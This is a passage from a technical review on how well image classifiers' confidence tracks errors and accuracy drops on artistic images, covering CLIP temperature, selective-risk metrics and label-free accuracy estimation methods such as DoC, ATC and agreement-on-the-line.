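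Pearce and colleagues estimated how much two problems weaken confidence as a way to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five small collections and tested each on the other four. AUROC fell by 7.4 points because some unfamiliar images had the same final features as familiar ones, and by 4.2 points because some features fell in regions where the network was overconfident. These proportions may not hold for art, because the tests used unrelated collections. When only the style changes, overlapping features can even be desirable, since a classifier that recognises a drawn cat may give it much the same features as a photographed one. The overlap is harmful when the drawn cat gets the features of a dog.

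### Weaker class separation on ImageNet-R

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) multiplied each feature by each last-layer weight and marked the unusually large products. For each class, they recorded how often each connection was marked. Separation is the average KL divergence between these patterns for different classes, and entropy measures how much the pattern varies within a class.

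| Network | Separation, photographs | Separation, ImageNet-R | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 0.299 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.577 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 0.155 | 0.191 |

Separation fell by 66% to 83%. ImageNet-R's easier set of classes probably doesn't explain the drop, since classes that are easy to tell apart should have more distinct patterns. Khaitan and Banerjee report higher entropy on ImageNet-R, but their figures show lower entropy for InceptionV3.

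Weaker separation is consistent with art producing less distinctive features, which would tend to narrow the gaps between logits. But the entropy here describes connections inside the network, not the softmax probabilities, so higher entropy does not show that confidence fell. A class's average pattern also can't show whether an individual feature vector shrank or turned towards a wrong class.

### Why CLIP is different

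CLIP turns an image into one vector and each class name into another, then scales them all to length 1. Its probability for class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos\theta_k / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos\theta_j / \tau)},$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the image vector and the text vector for class $k$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the temperature as 0.01, a value CLIP learned during training. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies each cosine by 100, so small differences in angle have a large effect. Three invented cases show how:

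| Image | Cosines with three class names | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.30, 0.27, 0.25 | 95% |
| Sketch, all cosines lower by 0.10 | 0.20, 0.17, 0.15 | 95% |
| Sketch, smaller gaps | 0.25, 0.24, 0.23 | 67% |

In the middle row, the sketch matches every class name less well than the photograph did, but confidence doesn't change. An overseer could detect the weaker match by recording the highest cosine as well as the confidence.

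Shrinking features can't lower CLIP's confidence in the way Kang and colleagues describe for ordinary classifiers, because CLIP rescales the final vector to a fixed length and adds no class biases. If features shrink earlier in the network, the final vectors of different images might all end up pointing in similar directions. Confidence would then depend on how close that shared direction is to each class name's text vector, and would not necessarily be low. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a new domain can also misalign image vectors with the fixed text vectors.

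The temperature is the same for every image, so setting it too low raises confidence on both photographs and art. This may be partly why fitting one temperature helped so much in Tu and colleagues' tests. But no temperature can correct the prediction for a sketch whose vector points towards the wrong class name.

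## Can confidence pick out the wrong answers among artistic images?

Confidence can pick out wrong answers on art to some extent. It tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, though much of the evidence comes from test sets that mix art with photographs. But if a confidence threshold is chosen on photographs, a much larger share of the answers it accepts on art will be wrong, because the model makes more errors on art overall. Other scores rank errors better than confidence for some networks and worse for others. Several published comparisons between art and photographs are also less informative than they look.

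### Measuring a referral system

Let $g_i$ be 1 if the system answers image $i$ and 0 if it refers it to a person, and let $e_i$ be 1 if its answer is wrong. Over $n$ images,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i e_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

A lower threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk too. To compare scores without picking a threshold, researchers plot selective risk against coverage and take the area under the curve (AURC). This area is the average selective risk as the system goes from answering only its most confident image to answering all of them.

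If a model's answers on four images, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. The AURC is their average, 0.146. An oracle would put the wrong answer last, which gives an AURC of 0.063.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because a classifier with few errors has a low AURC in almost any order. On a large test set with error rate $r$, random ordering gives an AURC of $r$ on average, and an oracle gives

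$$\mathrm{AURC}^* = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

The normalised form, NAURC, places a score between these two:

$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}{r - \mathrm{AURC}^*}.$$

An NAURC of 0 matches the oracle, 1 is no better than random, and anything above 1 is worse than random. The four-image example has an NAURC of 0.44. Some papers report only the numerator, called excess AURC.

### Why a threshold set on photographs fails on sketches

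In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs and 1,000 sketches, and gets 80% of the photographs and 30% of the sketches right. Suppose that for both kinds of image, a confidence threshold accepts 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
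| Photographs | 800 | 200 | 480 | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| Sketches | 300 | 700 | 180 | 70 | 25% | 28% |

Selective risk is seven times as high on sketches, even though the threshold separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. If the same holds at every other threshold, AUROC is also unchanged. The overseer would see coverage halve but would need labels to see the rise in selective risk.

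Selective risk is higher on sketches because the model's answers are less likely to be right before the threshold is applied. The threshold is six times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds of being right by six. This raises the odds from 4:1 to 24:1 on photographs, but only from 3:7 to 18:7 on sketches. To bring selective risk on sketches back to 4% while still accepting 60% of right answers, the threshold would have to accept only about 1% of wrong answers, which would require confidence scores that are much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

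A statistical guarantee does not solve this. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The method allows only thresholds that keep an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers below a target, here 5%. With entropy as the score, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. But the guarantee relies on future images coming from the same population as the labelled ones, so Gogulapati does not extend it to shifted images.

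An overseer could label some sketches and certify a new threshold on them. Certifying a 5% error rate with 95% confidence takes 59 accepted images, even with a single candidate threshold and no errors among those images. If the threshold accepts one sketch in five, that means labelling about 300 sketches, and more if any accepted answer is wrong.

### What the best possible score would be

Heng and Soh treat referral as a choice between two hypotheses about each image, that the classifier's answer is right or that it is wrong. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) to this choice. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ among those the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. By the lemma, for any share of right answers that the system refers needlessly, it accepts the fewest wrong answers if it refers the images with the lowest likelihood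 ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$. Any score that puts the images in the same order works equally well.

Bayes' rule connects this ratio to confidence. If $q(x)$ is the chance that the answer to image $x$ is right and $\pi$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

So $q(x)$ rises with the likelihood ratio, which is why no score can beat softmax confidence that equals $q(x)$ for every image. In the sketch example, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, but the classifier's confidence did not reflect the drop. According to the equation, 90% confidence that is accurate on photographs corresponds to only a 49% chance of being right on sketches. If confidence had equalled $q(x)$ on sketches too, a 90% threshold would have kept selective risk at or below 10%.

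Real networks don't meet this condition, so Heng and Soh also test scores that rely on other assumptions. One of these, the gap between the two largest logits, gives the best ranking if the classifier is calibrated for each image and nearly all the probability is on the top two classes. Temperature scaling doesn't affect the ranking by gap, because it multiplies every image's gap by the same factor. It can still change the ranking by softmax confidence, since its effect on each image's confidence depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes.

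Heng and Soh also use distances between feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image is from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features vary in each direction. They modify it by calculating one set of class averages from training images the classifier gets right and another from those it gets wrong. An image scores highly if it is close to the first set and far from the second. They prove that this score is optimal if the features in both groups follow normal distributions. A similar score based on nearest neighbours doesn't need that assumption, but its proof requires an unlimited number of training images.

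The proofs concern right and wrong answers on the images the system will be given, including art. In practice, the distances come from training images, so if a network was trained on photographs, nothing ensures that these distances still separate right answers from wrong ones on sketches.

### Confidence against its rivals

Heng and Soh tested these scores on EVA, a very large network, and on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. They used ImageNet photographs alone, then a mix of those photographs and ImageNet-Sketch images. With softmax confidence, EVA's AURC rose from 0.033 on the photographs to 0.082 on the mix. The logit gap gave lower, and therefore better, values of 0.023 and 0.059.

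Most of the increase in AURC comes from the extra errors rather than from worse ranking. Together, the AURC and NAURC imply that EVA got about 20% of the mix wrong. If softmax confidence had kept the NAURC it had on photographs, its AURC would still have risen to about 0.070 on the mix, and that rise is three quarters of the actual one.

The table gives NAURC, where lower is better.

| Score | EVA, photographs | EVA, mix with sketches | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, mix with sketches |
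|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.248 | 0.196 |
| Logit gap | 0.161 | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.225 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.322 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 1.19 |
| Modified Mahalanobis distance | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.392 | 0.390 |
| Modified distance plus logit gap | 0.155 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.215 |

For EVA, the combination of distance and logit gap ranked errors best on both sets. Heng and Soh conclude that it also works best for ResNet-50. This is true on average over their four test sets, but on the mix with sketches, plain softmax confidence beat all ten alternatives they tried. This exception matters because ResNet-50 is their only image classifier for which art was clearly a new style.

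This may be because ResNet-50 spreads its probability over many classes when given a sketch. That lowers softmax confidence, but the logit gap depends only on the top two classes. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse than random on the mix, so it must have ranked many wrong answers ahead of right ones.

Other work also suggests that distances add little unless researchers choose them carefully. In Gogulapati's test on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, adding a simple feature distance to confidence and entropy lowered AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%. Shin and Kim offer an explanation. Their distance score alone gained 5.6 points of AUROC when they compared each image only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with confidence, because confidence already contained most of the same information.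 Comparing with the predicted class still helped on natural shifts such as ImageNet-R, where comparing with all training images could be misleading.

### What a mixed test set hides

Heng and Soh use mixed test sets because a deployed system may receive both kinds of image. But a mixed set can make confidence look useful for finding errors even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among the sketches. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example gives every photograph 90% confidence and every sketch 30%. The AUROC is then 50%, the level of chance, within each set, but 75% on the two sets together, because the classifier is wrong more often on sketches.

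The same effect could explain why ResNet-50's NAURC under softmax confidence was lower on the mix than on photographs. The figures imply that the network misclassified about 27% of the photographs and, if the mix contains both test sets in full, about 76% of the sketches. A score that only separated photographs from sketches would then have an NAURC of about 0.5 on the mix, rather than the 1 expected from random ranking.

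ResNet-50's confidence probably did more than that. If it had ranked the photographs as well as it does when they are tested alone, and then placed all the sketches after them in random order, AURC on the mix would have been about 0.26. The measured value was lower, at 0.234, which suggests that confidence also helped rank errors among the sketches. The 0.26 is only a rough estimate, so confirming this would take separate results for the sketches.

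### Does CLIP find its errors more easily on art?

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, tested a mid-sized CLIP model that they had not tuned. The AUROC of its confidence was 69.7% on ImageNet photographs and 87.0% on ImageNet-R. At face value, CLIP's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better on art than on photographs.

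But CLIP chose among 1,000 class names for the photographs and only 200 for the art, and the shorter list has fewer near-identical classes. When CLIP gives two similar dog breeds nearly equal probabilities, its confidence is about the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

Zeng and colleagues also report an AUROC of 78.7% for the same model on photographs from only 100 ImageNet classes. Shortening the list of classes therefore added 9 points, about half the difference between ImageNet and ImageNet-R, without any change of style. A fair test would use photographs of ImageNet-R's own 200 classes, but they do not report that result.

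*ViLU* (2025) found that the AUROC of CLIP's softmax confidence, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, closely follows CLIP's accuracy across 13 collections. On satellite images, where CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time, AUROC was 64.1%. CLIP is more accurate when it chooses from a shorter list of classes, and its confidence then tends to rank answers better too.

Heng and Soh's results for a larger CLIP model need the same caution. The model's AURC under softmax confidence was 0.091 on ImageNet but only 0.020 on ImageNet mixed with ImageNet-R. It was lower on the mixed set because CLIP had fewer classes to choose from, not because adding art made the task easier.

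### The temperature changes CLIP's ranking

If a researcher replaces CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01 with 1, the top answer stays the same but the confidences become a different kind of score. Cosines between an image and the class names differ by only a few tenths at most, so the softmax is nearly flat, and for $K$ classes

$$\ln \hat{p} \approx s_{\max} - \bar{s} - \ln K,$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest cosine and $\bar{s}$ the average over all classes. Confidence then depends on how far the top class is above the average class. At 0.01, it depends almost entirely on how far the top class is above its closest rivals.

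Consider two invented images and 1,000 classes. For both, every class below the top two has a cosine of 0.15.

| | Highest cosine | Second highest | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.116% | 73% |
| Image B | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.112% | 97% |

At a temperature of 1, image A has the higher confidence, even though CLIP scores its top two classes almost equally. At 0.01, image A has the lower confidence.

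The choice probably matters in practice. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) compared several scores for a small CLIP model on ImageNet photographs. The highest cosine had an AUROC of 65.8%, while softmax confidence had 80.7%. Their printed softmax formula has no temperature, but the size of the gap suggests that they used CLIP's own. They also report 81.3% on ImageNet, after temperature scaling, for the mid-sized model that Zeng and colleagues tested.

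Zeng and colleagues set the temperature to 1 by default. If they did so for the untuned model, this could explain why they found an AUROC of only 69.7% on the same photographs. The 12-point difference between the two studies is two thirds as large as the difference they found between photographs and art. Their comparison therefore can't show how well CLIP's usual confidence ranks errors on art.

Heng and Soh also used a temperature of 1, apparently on plain products of image and text vectors. For CLIP on ImageNet, softmax confidence and the highest logit both had an NAURC of 0.542, as expected from a nearly flat softmax, while the logit gap had 0.246. On the mix with ImageNet-Sketch, softmax confidence had 0.524 and the gap had 0.234. The gap's large advantage may disappear at CLIP's own temperature, where softmax confidence also depends mainly on the closest rivals. EVA's results don't have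 this problem, because an ordinary classifier learns the scale of its logits during training.

### A column of sketch results that does not fit

Zeng and colleagues also report an AUROC of 79.4% for the untuned CLIP model on ImageNet-Sketch. That set has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so it would be the better comparison, but the figures for it are doubtful.

They give no accuracy for sketches, but it can be calculated from their AURC and excess AURC. The difference between the two is the oracle's AURC, which depends only on the error rate. This calculation gives an accuracy of 66.7% for ImageNet, exactly the figure they report. For ImageNet-R it gives about 72%, close to the 74.0% that *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports for the same kind of CLIP model. For ImageNet-Sketch it gives about 60%, but Chen and colleagues report 46.1%,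 or 48.3% with different wording around the class names.

The results for tuned models are even stranger. After prompt tuning with 16 examples per class, one method has an AUROC of 82.88% on sketches and 82.83% on photographs. Its AURCs on the two are also almost identical, and the sketch figures imply an accuracy of about 71%, the same as on photographs. Some of the reported sketch results may mistakenly come from photographs, so the 79.4% figure is not good evidence about sketches.

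### Restyling an image and counting votes

An overseer could also test an answer by changing the image's style. *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization* (Mehra, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes Test-Time Neural Style Smoothing, which makes several copies of the image in the styles of randomly chosen training images and has the classifier label each copy. If the share of copies with the most common label reaches a threshold, the system gives that label. Otherwise it abstains and refers the image to an expert.

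The copies come from AdaIN, the algorithm behind Stylized-ImageNet. A network $g$ turns the test image $x$ and a style image $x_s$ into feature maps. AdaIN then gives the maps of $x$ the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the style image's maps:

$$t = \sigma(g(x_s))\,\frac{g(x) - \mu(g(x))}{\sigma(g(x))} + \mu(g(x_s)).$$

A decoder turns $t$ back into a picture. If the classifier was trained on photographs, a painted dog becomes ten versions with photograph-like surfaces. The method needs only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities, and 15 copies add about 0.26 seconds per image.

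Mehra and colleagues compared this with abstaining at low softmax confidence. Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy on answered images against the share of images referred, and higher is better. The table covers ResNet-50 networks that they pretrained on ImageNet, trained on PACS photographs, and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches. RSC and SagNet are training methods meant to help networks cope with new styles.

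| Training method | Original art, confidence | Original art, restyling | Filtered images, confidence | Filtered images, restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.634 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
| RSC | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.630 | 0.654 |
| SagNet | 0.741 | 0.726 | 0.683 | 0.692 |

On the original art, restyling beat confidence only for the ordinary network. Across all four choices of training style, it beat confidence in 5 of 12 comparisons. On the filtered images, it did so in all 12. The researchers made those images by using AdaIN, the same algorithm used for restyling, to repaint PACS pictures in the styles of works from WikiArt, a collection of paintings. Restyling may therefore work well on them because it undoes a change made by AdaIN, which it could not do for a painter's choices of contour and lighting.

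Mehra and colleagues say confidence is a weak guide to errors because the system makes confident mistakes on unfamiliar styles. Their measure can't confirm this, because restyling changes the answers as well as the order in which the system refers them. Some of the gains from restyling may come from higher accuracy rather than better detection of errors.

On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, restyling did clearly worse than confidence. For ordinary networks trained on one style and tested on the other three, confidence scored 0.05 to 0.16 higher in all four cases. The network trained on photographs scored 0.789 with confidence and 0.685 with restyling. One likely cause is that classifiers often mislabel AdaIN's copies. Mehra and colleagues noticed this problem and tried to fix it by training on such copies. Votes are also a coarse score, because with ten copies the winning share can take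 at most ten values. Many images therefore tie, and the overseer can't tell which of them to refer first.

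## Can average confidence reveal an accuracy drop without labels?

Average confidence can reveal that a classifier trained on photographs has started to receive art, but it usually underestimates the drop in accuracy. Some later methods give better estimates, and for one network the best of them estimated its accuracy on sketches to within about 3 points. But every such method depends on an assumption about how the new images differ from the old ones, and an overseer can't fully check that assumption without labels.

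### When average confidence equals accuracy

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a batch of images, so that a share $p$ of its answers at confidence $p$ are right. Averaging over all the confidence levels gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{P}] = \sum_p p\,P(\hat{P}=p) = \sum_p P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)\,P(\hat{P}=p) = P(\hat{Y}=Y).$$

Average confidence can be computed without labels, and it matches accuracy if the classifier is well calibrated. The two can also match in a badly calibrated classifier if overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. But an overseer can't count on either condition for art, where several widely used ImageNet networks have calibration errors above 20%.

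### Subtracting the fall in confidence

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues proposed a simple correction in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They calculate the difference of confidences (DoC), which is average confidence on photographs minus average confidence on the new images. The simple version of the method treats this difference as the fall in accuracy:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{accuracy on photographs} - \text{DoC}.$$

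In the invented example of photographs and sketches, DoC is 32 points, so the estimate is 76 − 32 = 44%. This is closer to the true accuracy of 30% than the 50% from average confidence alone, but it is still too high.

The remaining 14 points are the lag, which is how much less confidence fell than accuracy. If a classifier is overconfident by $o$ points on photographs and the lag is $L$, its average confidence on the new images is $o + L$ points too high. The DoC estimate is $L$ points too high, because DoC corrects for the overconfidence on photographs but not for the lag.

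For a network that is underconfident on photographs, DoC can make the estimate worse. In the hypothetical severe shift for ConvNeXt, where confidence falls half as far as accuracy, average confidence overestimates accuracy by 10.6 points and DoC overestimates it by 20. DoC does worse than average confidence whenever the lag (the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence) is more than half the initial underconfidence.

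Guillory and colleagues also tried to estimate the lag. Using labelled ImageNet photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects, they fitted a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. If the line predicted a 1.25-point fall in accuracy for each one-point fall in confidence, the estimated accuracy in the invented example would be 36%. Predicting the true accuracy of 30% would require a fall of about 1.44 points for each point of confidence.

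They tested 12 networks on six natural shifts, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, newer photographs and video frames. When a test set had fewer classes than ImageNet, they compared it only with photographs of the shared classes.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 points |
| Average confidence | 9.2 points |
| DoC, simple version | 7.2 points |
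| DoC with the fitted line | 5.0 points |

The average of 5.0 points understates the method's error on art. The fitted line cut the error by nearly half on every test set, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch remained the hardest. Even with the line, the error on each was larger than that of plain average confidence on the other sets.

The method also failed to help one network, which had trained on photographs distorted with AugMix and DeepAugment. Guillory and colleagues suspect that the line gave a misleading estimate because training on similar distortions had made the network's confidence and accuracy on degraded photographs a poor guide to other shifts.

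A method that predicts accuracy well on degraded photographs may not do so on natural shifts. Fréchet distance, which compares the network's features on two sets of images, predicted accuracy on new kinds of degradation as well as difference of confidences (DoC) did, with an error of 3.9 points. On the natural shifts, it predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did.

A recent comparison is less favourable to DoC. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averaged the errors of several methods over 18 groups of tests. The simple version of DoC was off by 12.7 points and average confidence by 12.3, so correcting for miscalibration on photographs brought no overall benefit.

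### Counting the answers above a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead of averaging confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Score the classifier's answers on labelled photographs, using either confidence or negative entropy.
2. Choose the threshold so that the share of photographs above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy is 80%, then 80% of the photographs score above the threshold.
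3. Score the new images and take the share above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

The accuracy estimate can be correct even if the threshold puts some answers on the wrong side. On the photographs, as many wrong answers fall above the threshold as right answers fall below it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. The estimate for art is correct if they still cancel there.

An invented example with 1,000 photographs and 1,000 sketches shows how this can fail.

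| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right and above threshold | Wrong and above threshold | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 800 | 200 | 720 | 80 | 80% |
| Sketches, same confidence | 300 | 700 | 270 | 280 | 55% |
| Sketches, lower confidence | 300 | 700 | 180 | 120 | 30% |

In the middle row, 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have confidence above the threshold, just as on photographs. But wrong answers are much more common, so the estimate is 25 points too high. ATC gives the true 30% only if confidence also falls by the necessary amount among the right answers, the wrong answers or both.

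Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simple artificial case. Their classifier uses one feature that always indicates the correct class and another that is sometimes wrong, and the shift changes only how often the second feature is wrong. When they also removed the examples in which the reliable feature gave the strongest evidence, ATC overestimated accuracy. A faint sketch may be closer to this second case, because the lack of fur or shading weakens real evidence about the object.

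Their results on images were much better than this warning might suggest. For a DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling, ATC with entropy had an average error of 0.8 points across ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of newer photographs, compared with 6.0 points for average confidence and 5.8 for DoC. Because ImageNet-Sketch is one of the four sets, ATC's average error on it was at most 3.2 points.

On the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, the same version of ATC had an average error of 1.45 points over five test sets, two of which are art (ImageNet-R and the sketches). Its errors on those two therefore add up to at most 7.3 points.

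The details of the method matter, though. With confidence as the score and no temperature scaling, the average error on the first four sets was 3.9 points, so the error on sketches could have been as high as 15.5 points. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result for the same architecture. They fitted a line relating each score to accuracy on degraded photographs and found that ATC and DoC both strayed from it on ImageNet-Sketch. Their version of ATC used confidence as the score, and they describe no temperature scaling, which may partly explain the worse result.

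### Checking whether the answers are varied

Average confidence doesn't reflect which classes the network chooses. VGG-19, for example, often gave "envelope" as one of its top two answers for outline drawings of quite different objects. If a network puts most sketches in a few classes, many of its answers are probably wrong, even if its average confidence is high.

Deng and colleagues therefore tested scores that combine confidence with the variety of the answers. The best of their 12 scores was the nuclear norm. Let $P$ be a table of probabilities with a row for each of $n$ images and a column for each of $K$ classes. The score is

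$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\,n}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, which is large when the rows contain many strong and different patterns. The score is 1 if every answer has 100% confidence and the answers are spread evenly over the classes. If a network with 1,000 classes labelled every image in a large batch "envelope" at 100% confidence, average confidence would still be 1, but the nuclear norm would be only 0.03.

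Across several networks and collections of altered photographs, a linear fit using the nuclear norm explained an average of 98% of the variation in a network's accuracy, compared with 86% for average confidence. The largest differences came from particular networks. For a ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm explained 97% and average confidence only 54%, but on another collection of degraded photographs, both explained about 97% for the same network.

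The evidence on art consists of plots, in which a line relating the nuclear norm to accuracy, fitted on degraded photographs, also predicted accuracy well for ImageNet-Sketch and for a collection of bird paintings, drawings and cartoons. The overseer still needs labelled, degraded photographs to fit the line, because the nuclear norm is not itself an estimate of accuracy.

ImageNet-Sketch also suits the nuclear norm because it has about the same number of images in every class. In tests where the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, it became less reliable, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable. If a system suddenly receives many drawings of dogs, varied answers would suggest that it is making mistakes.

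Deng and colleagues also used the scores to rank many networks by accuracy on the same unlabelled images. On ImageNet-Sketch, both ATC and the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy, compared with 0.86 for average confidence. On DomainNet, the figures were 0.71 for ATC, 0.92 for the nuclear norm and 0.60 for average confidence. ATC has an advantage here because it uses each network's known accuracy on photographs. Ranking networks is also a different problem from detecting a drop in one network's accuracy.

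### Comparing several networks

Another approach is to measure how often networks agree. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) collected many networks and calculated the share of images that each pair labeled the same way, separately for familiar and new images.

They then transformed these shares with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and plotted one against the other. On many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The networks' accuracies, transformed in the same way, fell close to nearly the same line:

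$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new images}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar images}) + b.$$

Agreement can be measured without labels, so an overseer can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreements, then use a network's known accuracy on familiar images to estimate its accuracy on new ones. For ImageNet-V2, the newer set of photographs, fitting the agreements gave $a = 0.972$ and $b = -0.274$. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the estimated accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is then 66%, compared with 64% from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

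A more elaborate version also uses how often each network agrees with the others. Its average error was 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.1 for ATC, but its error was lower than ATC's on most of the other shifts. Copies saved during a single training run also worked, though slightly less well, so an overseer doesn't need many separately trained networks.

Agreement also offers a partial check on its own estimate, which the other methods lack. On microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, neither the agreements nor the accuracies formed a line. The overseer could have seen from the agreements alone that the estimate was unreliable. The estimate's error was 5.5 points, still less than half of ATC's.

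Baek and colleagues list no test sets that contain art. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends their method to large pretrained models after fine-tuning, but its image results cover CIFAR and degraded ImageNet photographs. On the ImageNet photographs, the simple version of DoC had a slightly lower relative error than the extended method, 13% compared with 14% to 15%.

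There are two reasons to expect agreement between networks to predict accuracy less well on art. First, networks trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes on drawings, and Li and colleagues point out that agreement can rise even when the answers are consistently wrong. Second, networks with different training data may not follow the same line relating accuracy on photographs to accuracy on art. For example, removing art from CLIP's training images roughly halved its accuracy on renditions but barely changed its accuracy on photographs, so no single line could predict the accuracy of both versions.

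Li and colleagues' method, FRAP, instead uses CLIP, a model trained on much broader data. FRAP runs CLIP on the same unlabelled images and adjusts CLIP's temperature until its probabilities are as close as possible to the tested network's. It then blends the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image. It scores each image by how closely the tested network's probabilities match the blend, and uses a threshold set on labelled images to turn the scores into an accuracy estimate, as ATC does.

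Over the 18 groups of tests, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 10.3 for treating CLIP's labels as correct. Replacing CLIP's output with random probabilities raised FRAP's error to 8.1 points, still below ATC's, so the improvement over ATC does not come entirely from CLIP's knowledge. The best variant used SigLIP, a similar model, at a fixed temperature and had an error of 5.7 points.

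The main results group natural shifts together, so they don't show how well FRAP works on art. CLIP is a promising second model to check against on art because its training data included many drawings and paintings. It would help less with a style missing from both models' training data, or with drawings that both models misclassify in the same way.

### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a classifier labels 100 ambiguous line drawings "wolf" at 60% confidence. Its accuracy is 100% if the artists drew wolves and zero if they drew huskies. The pixels and confidences are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only them must give the same accuracy estimate, which is wrong in at least one case.

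Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an overseer knows everything about the labelled photographs and has unlimited unlabelled art. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the art only if the assumptions about the shift, together with this information, determine how likely each label is for each artwork.

The proof starts with two possibilities that both fit everything the overseer knows but differ in how likely the labels are for some images. It then constructs a classifier that gives each of those images a label that is more likely under the second possibility than under the first. This classifier is more accurate under the second possibility, but the overseer's data are the same under both.

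One common assumption is that the same image would have the same correct label in either setting. This is usually reasonable for a change of style, since a drawing of a cat shows a cat wherever it appears. But labelled photographs then reveal the correct labels only for images that could also occur among the photographs. If the two kinds of image overlap in this way, the overseer can estimate the error rate by weighting the photographs:

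$$\text{error on art} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photo}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{art}}(X)}{p_{\text{photo}}(X)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}\neq Y\}\right].$$

Photographs that resemble the art get more weight, and the rest get less. A pen drawing may have no counterpart among the photographs, which leaves nothing to weight. Style shift mainly strains the assumption that the photographs and the art overlap, not the assumption that labels stay the same.

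Measurements inside a network also suggest that the overlap is weak. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) classifies ImageNet-R as a far shift, with a cosine distance of 0.34 from the training images at the network's final layer. Badly degraded photographs are slightly further away, at 0.38, while ImageNet-V2 counts as a near shift. A large distance makes an estimate based on similar photographs harder to trust, though it doesn't prove there is no overlap.

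Garg and colleagues show that overlap between features can be enough, even if the images look different, provided the features contain everything needed to determine the label and have the same meaning in both settings. A network that gives drawn and photographed cats the same features could meet these conditions. If a network instead gives a drawn cat the features of a photographed dog, the features overlap perfectly but lead to the wrong label.

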